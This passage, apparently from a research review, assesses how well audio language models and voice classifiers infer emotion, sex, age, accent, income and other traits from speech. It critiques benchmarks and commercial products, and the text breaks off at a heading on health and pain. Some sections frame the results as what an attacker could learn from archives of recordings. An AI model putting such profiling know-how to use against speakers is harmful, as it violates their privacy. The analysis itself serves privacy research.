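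Their fine-tuning experiment is more convincing than the probes. They wrote requests for which the right reply depends on who is speaking. For example, a child who asks how to fix a broken lamp should be told that an adult should help. They then trained small LoRA matrices in the first 15 layers of the language model on 9,000 synthetic recordings and left the speech encoder unchanged. GPT-4.1 scored each reply 1 if it suited the speaker, 0 if it was general and −1 if it suited the wrong kind of speaker. The table gives the average scores.

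| Model | Age | Sex | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, as released | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, fine-tuned | 0.945 | 0.965 | 0.503 |
| Kimi-Audio, as released | −0.005 | 0.085 | 0.018 |
| Kimi-Audio, fine-tuned | 0.940 | 0.965 | 0.625 |

As released, both models answered children and adults the same way. When a question about something dangerous was in a child's voice, Omni replied suitably 7% of the time before fine-tuning and 97% afterwards. Fine-tuning did not change the encoder, so the encoder's output must already have contained information about the speaker's age and sex. The fine-tuning took about 70 minutes on two data-centre graphics processors.

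Training only layers 15 to 27 of Omni still gave a score of 0.745 for age, so information about age must remain well past the layer where the probes began to fail. The same training had almost no effect in Kimi-Audio, which means the two models differ in how much of this information they keep.

The fine-tuned models may have learned some features of particular synthetic voices. When the speech came from other synthesisers, the share of Kimi-Audio's replies that suited the speaker's sex fell from 96.5% to between 68.5% and 75%, while Omni's share stayed at 90% or above.

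A model without a separate speech encoder offers another way to test the first explanation. Gemma-4-12B feeds 40-millisecond slices of sound almost directly into its language model. In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul, B. S. and colleagues (2026) found that a probe could account for 93% of the variation in pitch at layer 4, but only 46% at layer 24 and 24% at the last layer. The speaker's identity also became much harder to detect, while sex remained easier. A language model can thus lose vocal detail even without a separate encoder. However, the team gave the model no question, so no task required it to retain pitch information.

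In *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) went beyond probes and switched off neurons in the models. For each of five emotions, they chose the 0.5% of neurons in certain layers that responded to it most selectively. Switching these off reduced Omni-7B's accuracy on podcast clips with that emotion from 37% to 25% on average, while switching off random neurons had almost no effect. So the model uses an internal signal for emotion, but the signal need not come from the voice. The words in podcasts can also activate such neurons, and switching off neurons identified with pictures of faces also affected emotion recognition from speech.

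Together, these experiments count against the view that encoders discard the voice. The evidence is strong for age and sex, because the encoder's output contains the information and a short fine-tuning makes the model use it. The evidence is weaker for emotion. Fine-tuning closed only about half of the gap in Yang and colleagues' test, and *Is Text All You Need?* (2026) reports that a probe on Whisper's averaged vectors identified 57.6% of emotions, compared with 23.7% for always guessing the most common label. Whisper may well lose some emotional detail, but it keeps far more than zero-shot models use. ASOM uses the same frozen encoder to achieve its lead on corpora with neutral words.

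### Whether the source matters to an attacker

A model that relies mostly on the words can still infer attributes from any recording in which people talk about themselves. If a caller says "I'm sick of this" in a furious voice, the words convey the anger as well as the voice does. Someone who wants to know a stranger's mood may not care which of the two the model used. Omni-7B's score of 0.311 on podcasts is what an attacker could expect from such recordings either way.

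Whether a model relies on the voice or the words affects which recordings are revealing. When somebody reads out an address or orders a meal, the words carry little information about their mood, and current zero-shot models would recover much less of it than a classifier trained on the sound of speech. People can also control their words more easily than their tone, so avoiding personal topics gives a speaker some protection against a model that relies on words but little against one that relies on the voice.

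That protection works better for emotion than for stable traits. On ten corpora that mostly use fixed sentences, Omni-7B identified the speaker's sex correctly in 92.7% of clips, compared with 87.3% for ASOM. Such sentences rarely reveal who is speaking, so the model must have inferred sex from the voice. For traits that people do mention, such as age or occupation, a model could be relying on the words instead, so the HearSay benchmark includes its own transcript control.

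## Commercial voice models and human listeners

Most of the language models in the comparisons so far are open and have 3 to 13 billion parameters. Google and OpenAI sell models that are probably much larger, and companies such as Hume AI sell products designed specifically to judge voices. In tests from the second half of 2026, the best Gemini models usually identified which of two clips expressed an emotion more strongly, but no model was good at naming the emotion in a single clip. People also find it hard to name the emotion in a clip, and on some recordings they do worse than trained classifiers.

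### Naming an emotion and comparing two clips

In *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) tested 15 audio language models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and gpt-audio-1.5. The team works at Hume, which sells voice software and human ratings of voices, but none of the 15 models is Hume's. For one task, they also tested three specialised speaker-recognition networks.

| Task | Items | Guessing | Best audio language model | Best specialised network |
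|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the main emotion, from 48 labels | 150 clips | 2% | 22.7% | not tested |
| Choose the clip that expresses an emotion more strongly | 200 pairs | 50% | 88.5% | not tested |
| Decide whether two clips have the same speaker | 200 pairs | 50% | 69.0% | 89.5% |

The 22.7% in the first row represents 34 correct clips. Many of the 48 labels have similar meanings, so some of the wrong answers were probably close to the correct label. The benchmark has no human score for this task, but people choosing from such a long list would presumably also disagree often.

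Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved the 88.5% in the second row. As in the tests by Miller and colleagues, a second clip probably helps because it gives the model something to compare the first with. Someone with a large archive could therefore use such a model to sort recordings by how distressed the speakers sound, even though it often can't name the exact emotion.

The best Gemini models did just as well when the team joined the two clips into one recording with a beep between them, but some of the open models fell to chance or below.

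General models are much weaker at recognising speakers than the three specialised networks, which all scored above 81%. The specialised networks are therefore better for linking recordings of the same person.

Commercial models also do well at ranking clips by social attitude. *StanceBench* (2026) measures this with the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random clip with a given attitude higher than a random clip without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Gemini scored 0.96 for compassion and 0.86 for how the speaker relates to power. A GPT model had the best AUC on five of the nine attitudes. Gemini was weaker on attentiveness, scoring 0.76 compared with 0.87 for the open model Kimi-Audio.

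### Assistants that reply aloud

A voice assistant also has to act on what it hears. Hume AI's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* gives the example of a bank's assistant asking whether a customer recognises a suspicious transaction. A confident "yes" and a hesitant one have the same transcript but may call for different responses.

Ayllon and colleagues gave 15 assistants either a recording or only its transcript, and people rated the replies from 1 to 5. In nine scenarios with naturalistic speech, four assistants scored higher with the recording, ten scored lower and one scored the same. In ten scripted scenarios, ten assistants scored higher with the recording and five scored lower. GPT-Realtime-2 scored 0.17 points higher with the recording in both sets, while three Gemini assistants gained almost nothing from it in either.

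Many of these differences may be due to chance because there were so few scenarios, and nine assistants did better with the sound in one set but worse in the other. An assistant can also do worse with a recording because it mishears a word, even if it responds to the tone. Still, the results provide little evidence that most assistants benefit from hearing the speaker.

A related test scored replies to emotionally ambiguous speech. The highest score (3.36) went to a pipeline that processes the speech separately, typically by transcribing it, before GPT-4o writes a reply. GPT-Realtime-2, which takes in sound directly, scored 3.34.

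### Grading replies to emotional speech

*EmoS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison between commercial models and people. Its benchmark covers ten tasks in English and Chinese, grouped under perceiving, understanding, using and managing emotion. The model hears a conversation that ends with an assistant's reply and grades the reply from 1 to 4, rather than naming an emotion.

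In one example, a user sobs and says in a slow, sad voice they have just opened an employer's feedback on their interview. A reply that gently asks whether the news was bad gets a 4. One that recognises the sadness but sounds flat gets a 3, one that congratulates the user gets a 2, and one that asks about the salary and start date gets a 1. To grade correctly, a model has to recognise the tone of both speakers.

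The table shows the percentage of grades that exactly match the reference. Guessing yields about 26%. The last column covers the team's own model, also called EmoS.

| Task | Humans | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o-Audio | Qwen3-Omni | EmoS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving: hear an emotion behind neutral words | 86.0 | 48.8 | 40.0 | 28.8 | 90.8 |
| Perceiving: notice a need from a sigh or cough | 84.8 | 53.3 | 56.5 | 50.3 | 74.0 |
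| Understanding: follow a change of emotion | 82.5 | 54.0 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 80.8 |
| Understanding: link an emotion to an earlier event | 85.5 | 71.5 | 76.3 | 65.3 | 76.5 |
| Using: draw on the user's emotion to help with a task | 85.3 | 39.3 | 29.5 | 31.8 | 85.8 |
| Using: notice doubt and help the user rethink a plan | 82.0 | 45.8 | 34.0 | 29.3 | 87.3 |
| Managing: handle a delicate task, such as criticism | 86.0 | 49.8 | 48.3 | 49.5 | 75.5 |
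| Managing: soften bad news | 90.0 | 60.3 | 66.5 | 66.8 | 93.0 |
| Managing: calm an upset user | 88.0 | 56.8 | 56.3 | 65.0 | 89.0 |
| Managing: respond safely to harmful requests | 90.0 | 61.0 | 59.3 | 60.8 | 85.0 |
| Average | 86.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 | 50.1 | 83.8 |

On the English half alone, the averages were 84.8 for humans, 54.1 for GPT-4o-Audio, 53.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50.6 for Qwen3-Omni.

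The gap between humans and the better commercial model is 37 points when the words are neutral and 36 points when the user agrees to a plan in a doubtful voice. It is only 9 points for linking an emotion to an earlier event, which is usually mentioned in the conversation. This fits the evidence that general models rely heavily on words. The widest gap, 46 points, is for using the user's emotion to help with a task. That also requires judging how emotions affect thinking, so difficulty recognising emotion in the voice may not be the main problem.

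The scoring may exaggerate the models' weakness because it counts a grade that is one step off as completely wrong. If the four grades were equally common, a model that graded every reply one step too high, except those already at 4, would score 25%, although it would rank nearly all the replies correctly.

The human figures come from six graduate students. They had an advantage, since expert annotators had picked test items partly because people agreed on the grades.

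EmoS shows how much specialised training can add. It is a version of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which scored only 37.2 before the team trained it on about 70,000 graded replies. They first fine-tuned it on examples of correct grading. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces eight answers to each question and training favours those with above-average rewards. If the grade is Δ steps away from the reference, the main reward is

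R = 2 exp(−2Δ) for Δ < 3, and 0 for Δ = 3

An exact grade receives a reward of 2, an error of one step receives 0.27, and an error of two steps receives 0.04. The steep drop discourages the model from defaulting to safe middle grades. A further reward depends on whether the model's explanation supports its grade. Fine-tuning alone raised the score to 57.0, reinforcement learning alone to 73.2, and the two together to 83.8.

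Part of this gain is specific to the test. The language model DeepSeek-R1 wrote the conversations for both training and testing, and the same speech synthesiser voiced them. The team also tested the models on 531 items with real speech from YouTube, where EmoS scored 62.9, Gemini 2.5 Pro 43.3, Qwen3-Omni 39.4 and GPT-4o-Audio 36.0. EmoS's lead over Gemini was still large, but it shrank from 30 points to 20.

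Google and OpenAI have since released newer audio models, which may have closed some of the gap. In the single-utterance test by Miller and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro scored five points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### How well people recognise emotion

People who have to name an emotion from the voice alone do much worse than the students who graded replies. In CREMA-D, listeners who heard only the sound identified the intended emotion 40.9% of the time, according to *Utterance Level Feature Aggregation with Deep Metric Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition*. Guessing among the six emotions would give 17%. *Deep Learning Techniques for Speech Emotion Recognition, from Databases to Models* reports 223,260 ratings by 2,443 people for the whole corpus, which also includes video.

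Listeners' accuracy depends strongly on the recordings. Listeners to the Albanian clips described earlier were right 73% of the time, but the team had selected the speakers for clarity. Voices do carry fine distinctions that listeners share. Hume AI's *Our Science* cites research in which listeners in the United States and India distinguished at least 12 emotional meanings in speech with the words held constant. That result is for listeners as a group, and any one of them may still misjudge the emotion in a particular clip.

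These figures make some of the earlier results look less poor. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised the emotion in 35% of LISTEN's clips with neutral words, some of which come from CREMA-D. LISTEN has more emotions to choose from, so the model may be nearly as accurate as an ordinary listener.

Other systems score well above listeners. The best trained classifier in VoxEmo reached a macro-F1 of 76.6 on CREMA-D, and zero-shot Qwen2-Audio reached 66.2. The difference between macro-F1 and accuracy is unlikely to explain gaps this large. The classifier had trained on other clips from the corpus, so it could learn, for example, how such actors tend to perform disgust, which a listener new to the corpus would not know.

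Qwen2-Audio should not have had this advantage, so its high score is another reason to suspect that CREMA-D was in its training data. Speech models can memorise public test sets. When Ayllon and colleagues silenced names and numbers in recordings from a transcription benchmark, some of the 11 models they tested still output the missing words.

### Why a system can beat a single listener

With natural speech, the label comes from listeners, so their disagreement limits how well any system can score. On MSP-Podcast, Fleiss' kappa is 0.41. The formula is

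κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

where P is the share of pairs of listeners who agree and P_e is the share who would agree by chance. If P_e were 20%, a kappa of 0.41 would mean that two listeners chose the same emotion 53% of the time.

Suppose that 60% of all possible listeners would hear a clip as angry and 40% would hear it as sad. Five of them vote, and the majority becomes the label. The label will be "angry" with a probability of

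10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

The best possible system always answers "angry" for such clips and is right 68% of the time. More training could not raise this accuracy, because the remaining errors depend on which five people happened to vote.

A single new listener does worse. This person says "angry" with a probability of 0.6 and "sad" with a probability of 0.4, and so matches the label with a probability of

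0.6 × 0.68 + 0.4 × 0.32 = 0.54

The system scores 14 points higher than a single listener because it has learned what most listeners would say, whereas each listener gives a personal impression. It does not detect anything that people cannot hear. Both do better on clearer clips. If 80% of listeners would hear anger, the system is right 94% of the time and a single listener is right 77% of the time.

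Even a true claim that software beats a human rater may therefore mean only that the software predicts the crowd's opinion better than one member of the crowd does.

### Hume's products for judging voices

In autumn 2026, Hume AI introduced two products for judging recordings, both described in Releasebot's *Hume Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's announcements. One of them, the Expression API, was released in October and scores speech on 414 descriptions of emotion and 190 vocal qualities, such as raspy or monotone. On its developer page *Expression measurement*, the company suggests using the scores to route or monitor live calls. Elsewhere in its documentation, it suggests investigating whether expression helps to predict outcomes such as mental health or customer satisfaction.

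Hume describes the scores as estimates of how people are likely to perceive an expression. It trained the emotion model on more than 210,000 labelled recordings, mostly of performed speech.

The Audio Decision API, from November, takes any question about a recording and a set of possible answers. A customer might ask whether a caller sounds frustrated, how patient an agent sounds on a scale, or where in the recording somebody sighs. For questions with fixed answers, the service returns a probability for each answer without needing a transcript. To the user, it works much like ASOM, the research system that Bellver-Soler and colleagues described a month earlier.

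Hume reports that it tested the Expression API directly on emotion recognition, using more than 9,000 recordings from 32 public corpora. Its model had the highest AUC of 11 systems, with a statistically significant lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash. On Hume's own ratings of finer emotions in 16 languages, the two models performed about equally.

The company ran these tests itself, and public corpora may have been in any of the models' training data. The AUC also measures only whether a model ranks clips correctly. A system can rank clips fairly well and still almost never choose the right label, as ASOM did with unfamiliar emotions.

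The evidence for the Audio Decision API is less informative about emotion. Hume states that the model agreed with a panel's average judgement 70.7% of the time, compared with 56.5% for an individual rater, but does not specify in the announcement what the panel judged. Based on the example above, a system that has learned the majority view would show about the same difference.

Hume then published results on 11 public benchmarks, none of which mainly tests emotion. Four concern how natural, clear or enjoyable audio sounds. Two others test how well a model hears the way people speak. ParaPair compares the speed, emphasis and style of two clips, and EmphAssess tests whether a model can tell which words a speaker stresses. The table gives accuracy on these two, with the average time and cost per question.

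| Model | ParaPair | EmphAssess | Seconds per question | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hume Audio Decision | 93.0% | 98.7% | 0.22 | $0.28 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 89.3% | 57.9% | 5.22 | $4.43 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.6% | 72.6% | 3.33 | $1.00 |
| gpt-audio-1.5 | 75.4% | 33.2% | 0.68 | $3.37 |
| Gemini Decision 1 | 66.1% | 32.7% | 0.42 | $0.05 |

Gemini 4 Hydrogen, Google's newest general model included here, is good at comparing clips but much worse at finding stressed words, so even recent models still miss vocal detail. Hume's near-perfect score on EmphAssess could mean that its model detects stress better or that it was trained on similar material. Hume says it kept the test files of four other benchmarks out of training, but does not say this about EmphAssess.

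Hume's probabilities also appear to be well calibrated, unlike those of the zero-shot models on podcasts. On an internal test set, when Hume's model was 75% confident, the crowd chose the same answer 74% of the time. Qwen3-Omni, by contrast, matched the crowd only 46% of the time in one group of answers where it was 97% confident. Hume's calibration was less exact on public benchmarks of audio quality, with average errors of 4 to 11 percentage points.

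In its earlier article on the benchmark, Hume warned that automated judges are "not yet a substitute for human listeners" where judgements depend on perception and social context. Ayllon and colleagues compared seven audio language models with people at rating how expressively synthetic voices spoke. The models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.47 with the human ratings, which fell to 0.25 after excluding tests where the text or instructions made the intended emotion obvious. Hume's own model was not among the seven and may do better, but the company still advises customers to check the model's answers against human ratings.

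The low price makes it practical to ask questions about whole archives. At $0.28 per 1,000 questions, asking whether the speaker sounds frustrated in each of 40,000 short clips would cost about $11. Google's Gemini Decision 1, which also returns a probability for each answer, would cost about $2 for the same task.

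## Age, sex, accent, health and social standing

Someone who can ask an audio language model whether each speaker in an archive sounds frustrated can also ask about the speakers' age, origin or income. Wang and colleagues tested 13 audio language models on such questions in HearSay, a privacy benchmark published in January 2026. They concluded that the models infer private attributes, including social ones such as income, from the voice alone. Their results support this for sex and, in the better models, for accent. Most models did little better than guessing on age. The highest scores on income and education probably come from unevenly distributed labels rather than from anything in the voice.

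### How HearSay tests the models

HearSay has 22,064 clips and covers eight attributes: age, sex, accent, education, income, social class, weight and health. Most of the clips come from videos of public lectures. A software agent read each speaker's official biography and public records, filled in the attributes, and marked each one as stated or deduced. The team discarded the deduced attributes, and people checked the rest against the source text.

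Weight and health change over time, so a biography can't show what they were on the day of the lecture. The team took the clips for these attributes from older corpora. The weight clips come from NISP, which has recordings of 345 speakers with their height and weight. The health clips come from VocalSound, a collection of coughs, laughs, sighs and throat clearing, so they contain no speech. Some of the age clips come from VoxCeleb2, a large collection of celebrity speech from YouTube.

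The prompt described the model as a "Forensic Vocal Profiler", with instructions to judge the attribute from the sound of the voice and ignore the words. The prompt did not list the possible answers. GPT-4o-mini then compared each free-text answer with the label, and refusals counted as errors.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The number of classes comes from the team's published examples, and the guessing column assumes that a model picks each class equally often.

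| Attribute | Classes | Guessing | Average of 9 open models | Qwen3-Omni-Flash | MiniCPM-o-2.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | 50.0 | 92.9 | 96.4 | 89.7 | 93.9 | 96.4 |
| Accent | 7 | 14.3 | 25.9 | 28.4 | 22.1 | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Age | 4 | 25.0 | 30.5 | 20.8 | 50.3 | 38.6 | 50.3 |
| Social class | 3 | 33.3 | 26.6 | 8.0 | 18.5 | 47.2 | 47.2 |
| Income | 3 | 33.3 | 25.9 | 61.2 | 1.1 | 34.6 | 61.2 |
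| Education | 4 | 25.0 | 14.5 | 58.3 | 5.9 | 9.2 | 58.3 |
| Weight | 4 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 40.3 | 8.1 | 39.1 | 43.8 |
| Health | 2 | 50.0 | 42.9 | 48.3 | 4.4 | 45.0 | 49.6 |

On average, the open models beat guessing by 43 points on sex, 12 on accent and 6 on age. They matched guessing on weight and did worse than guessing on the other four attributes.

Wang and colleagues state that inference from audio "surpasses random baselines by 46.4%", which equals the best model's margin on sex alone (96.4 minus 50). The margin averaged over all eight attributes is 25.6 points using the best model for each attribute, and 3.5 points for the average open model.

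### Why some scores fall below guessing

A model that knows nothing about a speaker's income but picks one of three equally common classes should be right a third of the time. MiniCPM-o-2.6 scored 1.1% because it refused to answer 96% of the income questions. One can correct for this by dividing the score by the share of questions the model answered:

accuracy on answered questions = score / (1 − refusal rate)

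This gives 24% for MiniCPM-o-2.6 and 64% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused 46% of the income questions. Gemini's figure is higher than Qwen3-Omni-Flash's 61%, so the models' ranking on income depends heavily on how often they refused to answer.

Refusals do not explain every low score. Kimi-Audio scored 2.0% on income but refused only 6% of the questions. GPT-4o-Audio answered 37% of the questions about sex and got 12% of those right, although there were only two classes. In many cases it probably described the voice without naming a sex, which the automated judge would count as wrong and not as a refusal.

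The judge could also be too lenient. Wang and colleagues present "50-60 years old" as a successful estimate for both a speaker labelled "senior adult" and one labelled "elderly". They also accept "Master's or Doctorate" for a speaker with a master's degree. A prompt that listed the classes would have avoided both problems.

### What the controls show

In the first of HearSay's two controls, the models received only transcripts, and even the best scores fell well below chance. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the information comes from the voice. But a score below chance again suggests that the models refused or gave unusable answers, so the control can't show that the words were uninformative. The published examples suggest that words did matter. One model cited vocabulary and sentence structure to explain why a speaker sounded middle-class, despite the instruction to ignore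 them.

Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026) used a better control in *Beyond the Transcript*. They had a speech synthesiser read each transcript aloud, once in a female voice and once in a male voice, and compared each model's accuracy on these readings with its accuracy on the original recording. The words are the same, so the difference in accuracy mostly reflects the original voice and background sound. For example, when asked the speaker's sex, a model that judges by the voice will be right on one reading and wrong on the other.

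The comparison between original recordings and synthetic readings covered 30 tasks about the recording as a whole, including sex, age, accent, emotion and background noise. The 19 open models averaged 46.7% on the original recordings, 9.8 points more than on the synthetic readings. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 75.3%, a gain of 27.7 points. Adding the recording to a written transcript gave similar gains, 8.0 points for the open models and 23.8 for Gemini. The newest Google model in HearSay is Gemini 2.5 Pro, so that benchmark may understate what current commercial models can infer.

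In HearSay's second control, the team asked each question repeatedly with empty audio, measured how often the model gave its most common answer, and checked whether this share changed with real recordings. For Qwen3-Omni-Flash it changed considerably, which shows that the recordings affect the model's answers but not that the answers are correct.

Wang and colleagues report that another open model, MERaLiON, gave almost the same distribution of answers on social attributes such as income with and without a recording. Yet it scored 51.7% on income, the second-highest score of all. Answers that ignore the recording would score 33% if the three income classes were equally common. The team describes the classes as well balanced, but this score suggests that one class accounts for at least half of the clips.

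Qwen3-Omni-Flash's 61.2% is therefore not strong evidence that a voice reveals income. If most of the lecturers have high incomes, a model can score well by answering "high income" whenever a speaker sounds polished. In one example, the model's output cited the speaker's "professional, polished tone" as the reason for this answer.

### Whether reasoning increases the risk

Wang and colleagues also asked the models to describe the voice and reason step by step before answering. They report that this raised Qwen3-Omni-Flash's accuracy by 22.1 points on accent (which they call a 4.5-fold improvement), 10.8 on income and 7.0 on education.

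These numbers do not fit the main table if its scores come from direct questions. Adding 22.1 points to 28.4% gives 50.5%, which is only a 1.8-fold improvement. If 28.4% is instead the score with reasoning, the model started from 6.3%, and the improvement is indeed 4.5-fold. The losses reported for other models also suggest that the table gives scores with reasoning. Kimi-Audio reportedly lost 13.7 points on income through reasoning, which is impossible if it started at 2.0% but possible if it ended there. Likewise, Qwen2.5-Omni reportedly lost 23.5 points on weight, where the table gives 19.1%.

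The main table therefore appears to contain the scores with reasoning. On accent, reasoning raised Qwen3-Omni-Flash's score from less than half the chance level to twice the chance level. Some of this gain may have come from the judge being able to match its answers to a class more easily. Two other models got much worse with reasoning, so the experiment does not show that reasoning generally makes models better at profiling people.

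### Ranking the attributes

HearSay did not test trained classifiers, but other studies did, and some tested both kinds of system on the same recordings. Together, these studies support the following ranking.

| Attribute | Evidence that software can infer it from speech | Shared test of general models and trained systems |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Strong for both kinds of system | Yes |
| Accent | Strong for broad regions, moderate for finer groups | Yes, for region |
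| Age | Moderate, for broad age groups | Yes |
| Pain | Weak, and only for trained classifiers | Same corpus |
| Profession | Weak, and only for trained classifiers | None |
| Social class, income, education | Very weak | None |
| Weight | Very weak | None |
| General health | None from HearSay, whose clips contain no speech | None |

The best shared test for age, sex and accent comes from Nam, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *SpeakerLLM*. Their system combines a frozen speaker-recognition network with a small language model and answers questions about the speaker in text. They trained it on 531 hours of speech, including celebrity interviews from VoxCeleb1, and tested it on other VoxCeleb1 recordings. They gave the general models the same questions with the possible answers listed. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

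| System | Sex (2 classes) | Region (8 classes) | Age (10 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 12.5 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 99.8 | 76.0 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 99.1 | 75.7 | 20.3 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 99.9 | 59.8 | 23.2 |
| SpeakerLLM, trained for the task | 99.9 | 83.1 | 39.8 |

Much simpler systems can also infer several attributes. In *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia (2026) used a ready-made speaker-recognition network to turn each clip into 192 numbers, then trained a small classifier for each attribute on those numbers. They used about 1.1 million clips by 5,994 speakers from VoxCeleb2. The labels came from the corpus itself, Wikipedia and YouTube, with nationality as a proxy for accent.

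The test covers 118 new speakers. For speakers with several clips, the team averaged the probabilities across the clips before choosing a label. The baseline is a random answer that picks common classes more often than rare ones.

| Attribute | Classes | Baseline | From one clip | From several clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | 55% | 99% | 99% |
| Age | 3 | 71% | 76% | 83% |
| Accent (nationality) | 29 | 39% | 64% | 75% |
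| Profession | 6 | 42% | 53% | 60% |

The baseline understates how well a system can do without listening. If class i makes up a share q_i of the test, a random answer with the same shares is right with a probability of

Σ_i q_i²

For example, age groups with shares of 83%, 12% and 5% would produce the baseline for age, since 0.83² + 0.12² + 0.05² = 0.71. Always guessing the largest group would then be right 83% of the time, which matches the classifier's accuracy with several clips. That accuracy therefore does not show that the classifier learned anything useful about age.

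By the same calculation, the most common nationality can make up at most 62% of the test, so the classifier must use information from the voice to score 75% on accent. The most common profession could make up as much as 63%, so the result for profession is much less certain.

### Sex

Both general models and trained classifiers identify a speaker's sex almost perfectly in clean recordings. In *Vox-Profile*, Feng, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained Whisper-based classifiers for a range of speaker traits, and these reached 98.0% for sex across three corpora. This is consistent with the anatomical differences between male and female voices, though Feng and colleagues note that the acoustic difference is less clear for young children and people with atypical voices.

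A model can recognise a speaker's sex without being able to describe the voice. Nam and colleagues asked models whether a speaker's pitch was very low, low, normal, high or very high for their sex. The general models scored 22% to 24%, close to the 20% expected from guessing, while SpeakerLLM scored 72%.

Results are less uniform on varied recordings. *Benchmarking LLMs on the Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)* (Allauzen, Bagby and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's Gemini models with LAION CLAP, a small contrastive model that, like CLSP, matches sounds to written descriptions. It used two multilingual collections, Speech-MASSIVE (spoken requests) and SVQ (spoken questions recorded with varying amounts of background noise). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

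| Model | Speech-MASSIVE | SVQ |
|---|---|---|
| LAION CLAP | 95.2 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 86.0 | 76.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.1 | 87.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.6 | not reported |
| Gemini 3 Flash | not reported | 88.0 |

The small model beat every tested Gemini model on SVQ but lost to the two larger Gemini models on Speech-MASSIVE. Allauzen and colleagues say they don't know whether Speech-MASSIVE was in the Gemini models' training data. Two GPT-4o audio models refused the task.

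LAION CLAP is not reliable on every dataset, though. *Towards Fine-Grained and Multi-Granular Contrastive Language-Speech Pre-training* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that it correctly identified the sex of the RAVDESS actors in only 58.6% of clips, while the team's own contrastive model, CLSP, did so in all of them. The recordings are clean studio speech, so poor audio can't explain the errors. LAION CLAP learned from descriptions of sounds in general, not specifically of voices, and the wording of the descriptions can also affect how well they match a clip.

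Some general models also fail to identify a speaker's sex reliably. In tests by Peng and colleagues, Gemma-4-12B, the model without a separate speech encoder, identified sex correctly in 52.4% of IEMOCAP clips, compared with 96.5% for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. LoRA training on other recordings raised Gemma's score to 75.5%. An attacker would therefore have to choose a model with some care, but many are adequate.

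### Accent

Accent is the other attribute on which HearSay has good evidence. It uses seven broad accent groups: English, Germanic, Romance, Slavic, Arabic, South Asian and East Asian. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right group in 54% of clips, almost four times the rate of guessing, and three other models scored between 36% and 40%.

The speakers' words probably contributed little to the models' accent judgements. In the published examples, the models' explanations for several speakers include words such as "Stella", "slabs" and "Wednesday". All three are in the passage that every speaker reads for the Speech Accent Archive, a public collection of English accents. If many of the accent clips come from this archive, the models had to rely on pronunciation. The archive may also have been in their training data, which would make the task easier.

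The general models scored up to 76% on region in the SpeakerLLM comparison, but this is less impressive than it looks. A deliberately simple version of SpeakerLLM got 49.5% of the regions right, even though it was no better than guessing at deciding whether two clips had the same speaker. One region may well account for about half of the clips. The better general models still score far above 49.5%, and SpeakerLLM scores only seven points higher than the best of them.

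Trained classifiers can make finer distinctions. Feng and colleagues combined 11 corpora of English speech and sorted the speakers into 16 groups, such as Scottish, Welsh, South Asian and Slavic.

| Speech encoder | 3 broad groups | 16 narrow groups |
|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN (speaker recognition) | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| HuBERT Large | 85.4% | 49.1% |
| WavLM Large | 92.9% | 65.7% |
| Whisper Large | 92.8% | 75.8% |

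The choice of encoder matters much more for the narrow groups than for the broad ones. Rahman and colleagues' classifiers use the same type of encoder as the weakest system in the table, so a better encoder might improve their results on accent.

No study has tested general models and trained classifiers on the same narrow accent groups. Even a correct accent label can mislead, because an accent reflects the languages and places a person grew up with. Feng and colleagues argue that nationality "is not reliably inferable from speech alone", particularly for multilingual people or those whose families have migrated. Guessing a speaker's citizenship or ethnicity from their accent is a second inference, which adds its own errors.

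### Age

Age is harder to infer because, according to Feng and colleagues, vocal characteristics settle at around 18 and stay fairly stable until about 60, when changes become more noticeable. Sex, anatomy and speaking habits also affect how old a voice sounds. The researchers therefore recommend using broad age groups rather than exact ages.

Their best classifier sorted speakers into three age groups (under 30, 30 to 60, and over 60) with an accuracy of 69.5% and a macro-F1 of 0.643. Always giving the same answer would yield a macro-F1 of at most 0.33, so the classifier does use information about age.

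The difference between general and trained systems is larger for age than for sex or region. SpeakerLLM placed 39.8% of speakers in the correct age band out of ten, compared with 23.2% for the best general model. Most of the adult bands cover ten years, so some errors may be near misses. In HearSay, MiniCPM-o-2.6 scored 50.3% with four age groups, about twice the rate expected from guessing, but this result depends on a judge that sometimes accepted the same estimate for two different groups.

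Contrastive models have also done poorly at identifying age. Yang, Han and colleagues had them match clips from CREMA-D to one of four descriptions of the speaker: child, young adult, middle-aged or older. CLSP was correct for 40.6% of clips and LAION CLAP for 1.3%. LAION CLAP probably chose "child" for most clips, which was always wrong because the actors are all adults.

Podcasts are a more realistic test. *SPARC* (2026), a collection of podcast speech, labels the age and sex of many of its speakers with the classifiers from Vox-Profile, and accent with a related classifier. Three annotators checked 50 recordings per attribute, and their agreement with the labels was 88% for accent but only 64% for age. They judged age by ear, so some of the disagreement may reflect their own errors.

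### Health and pain

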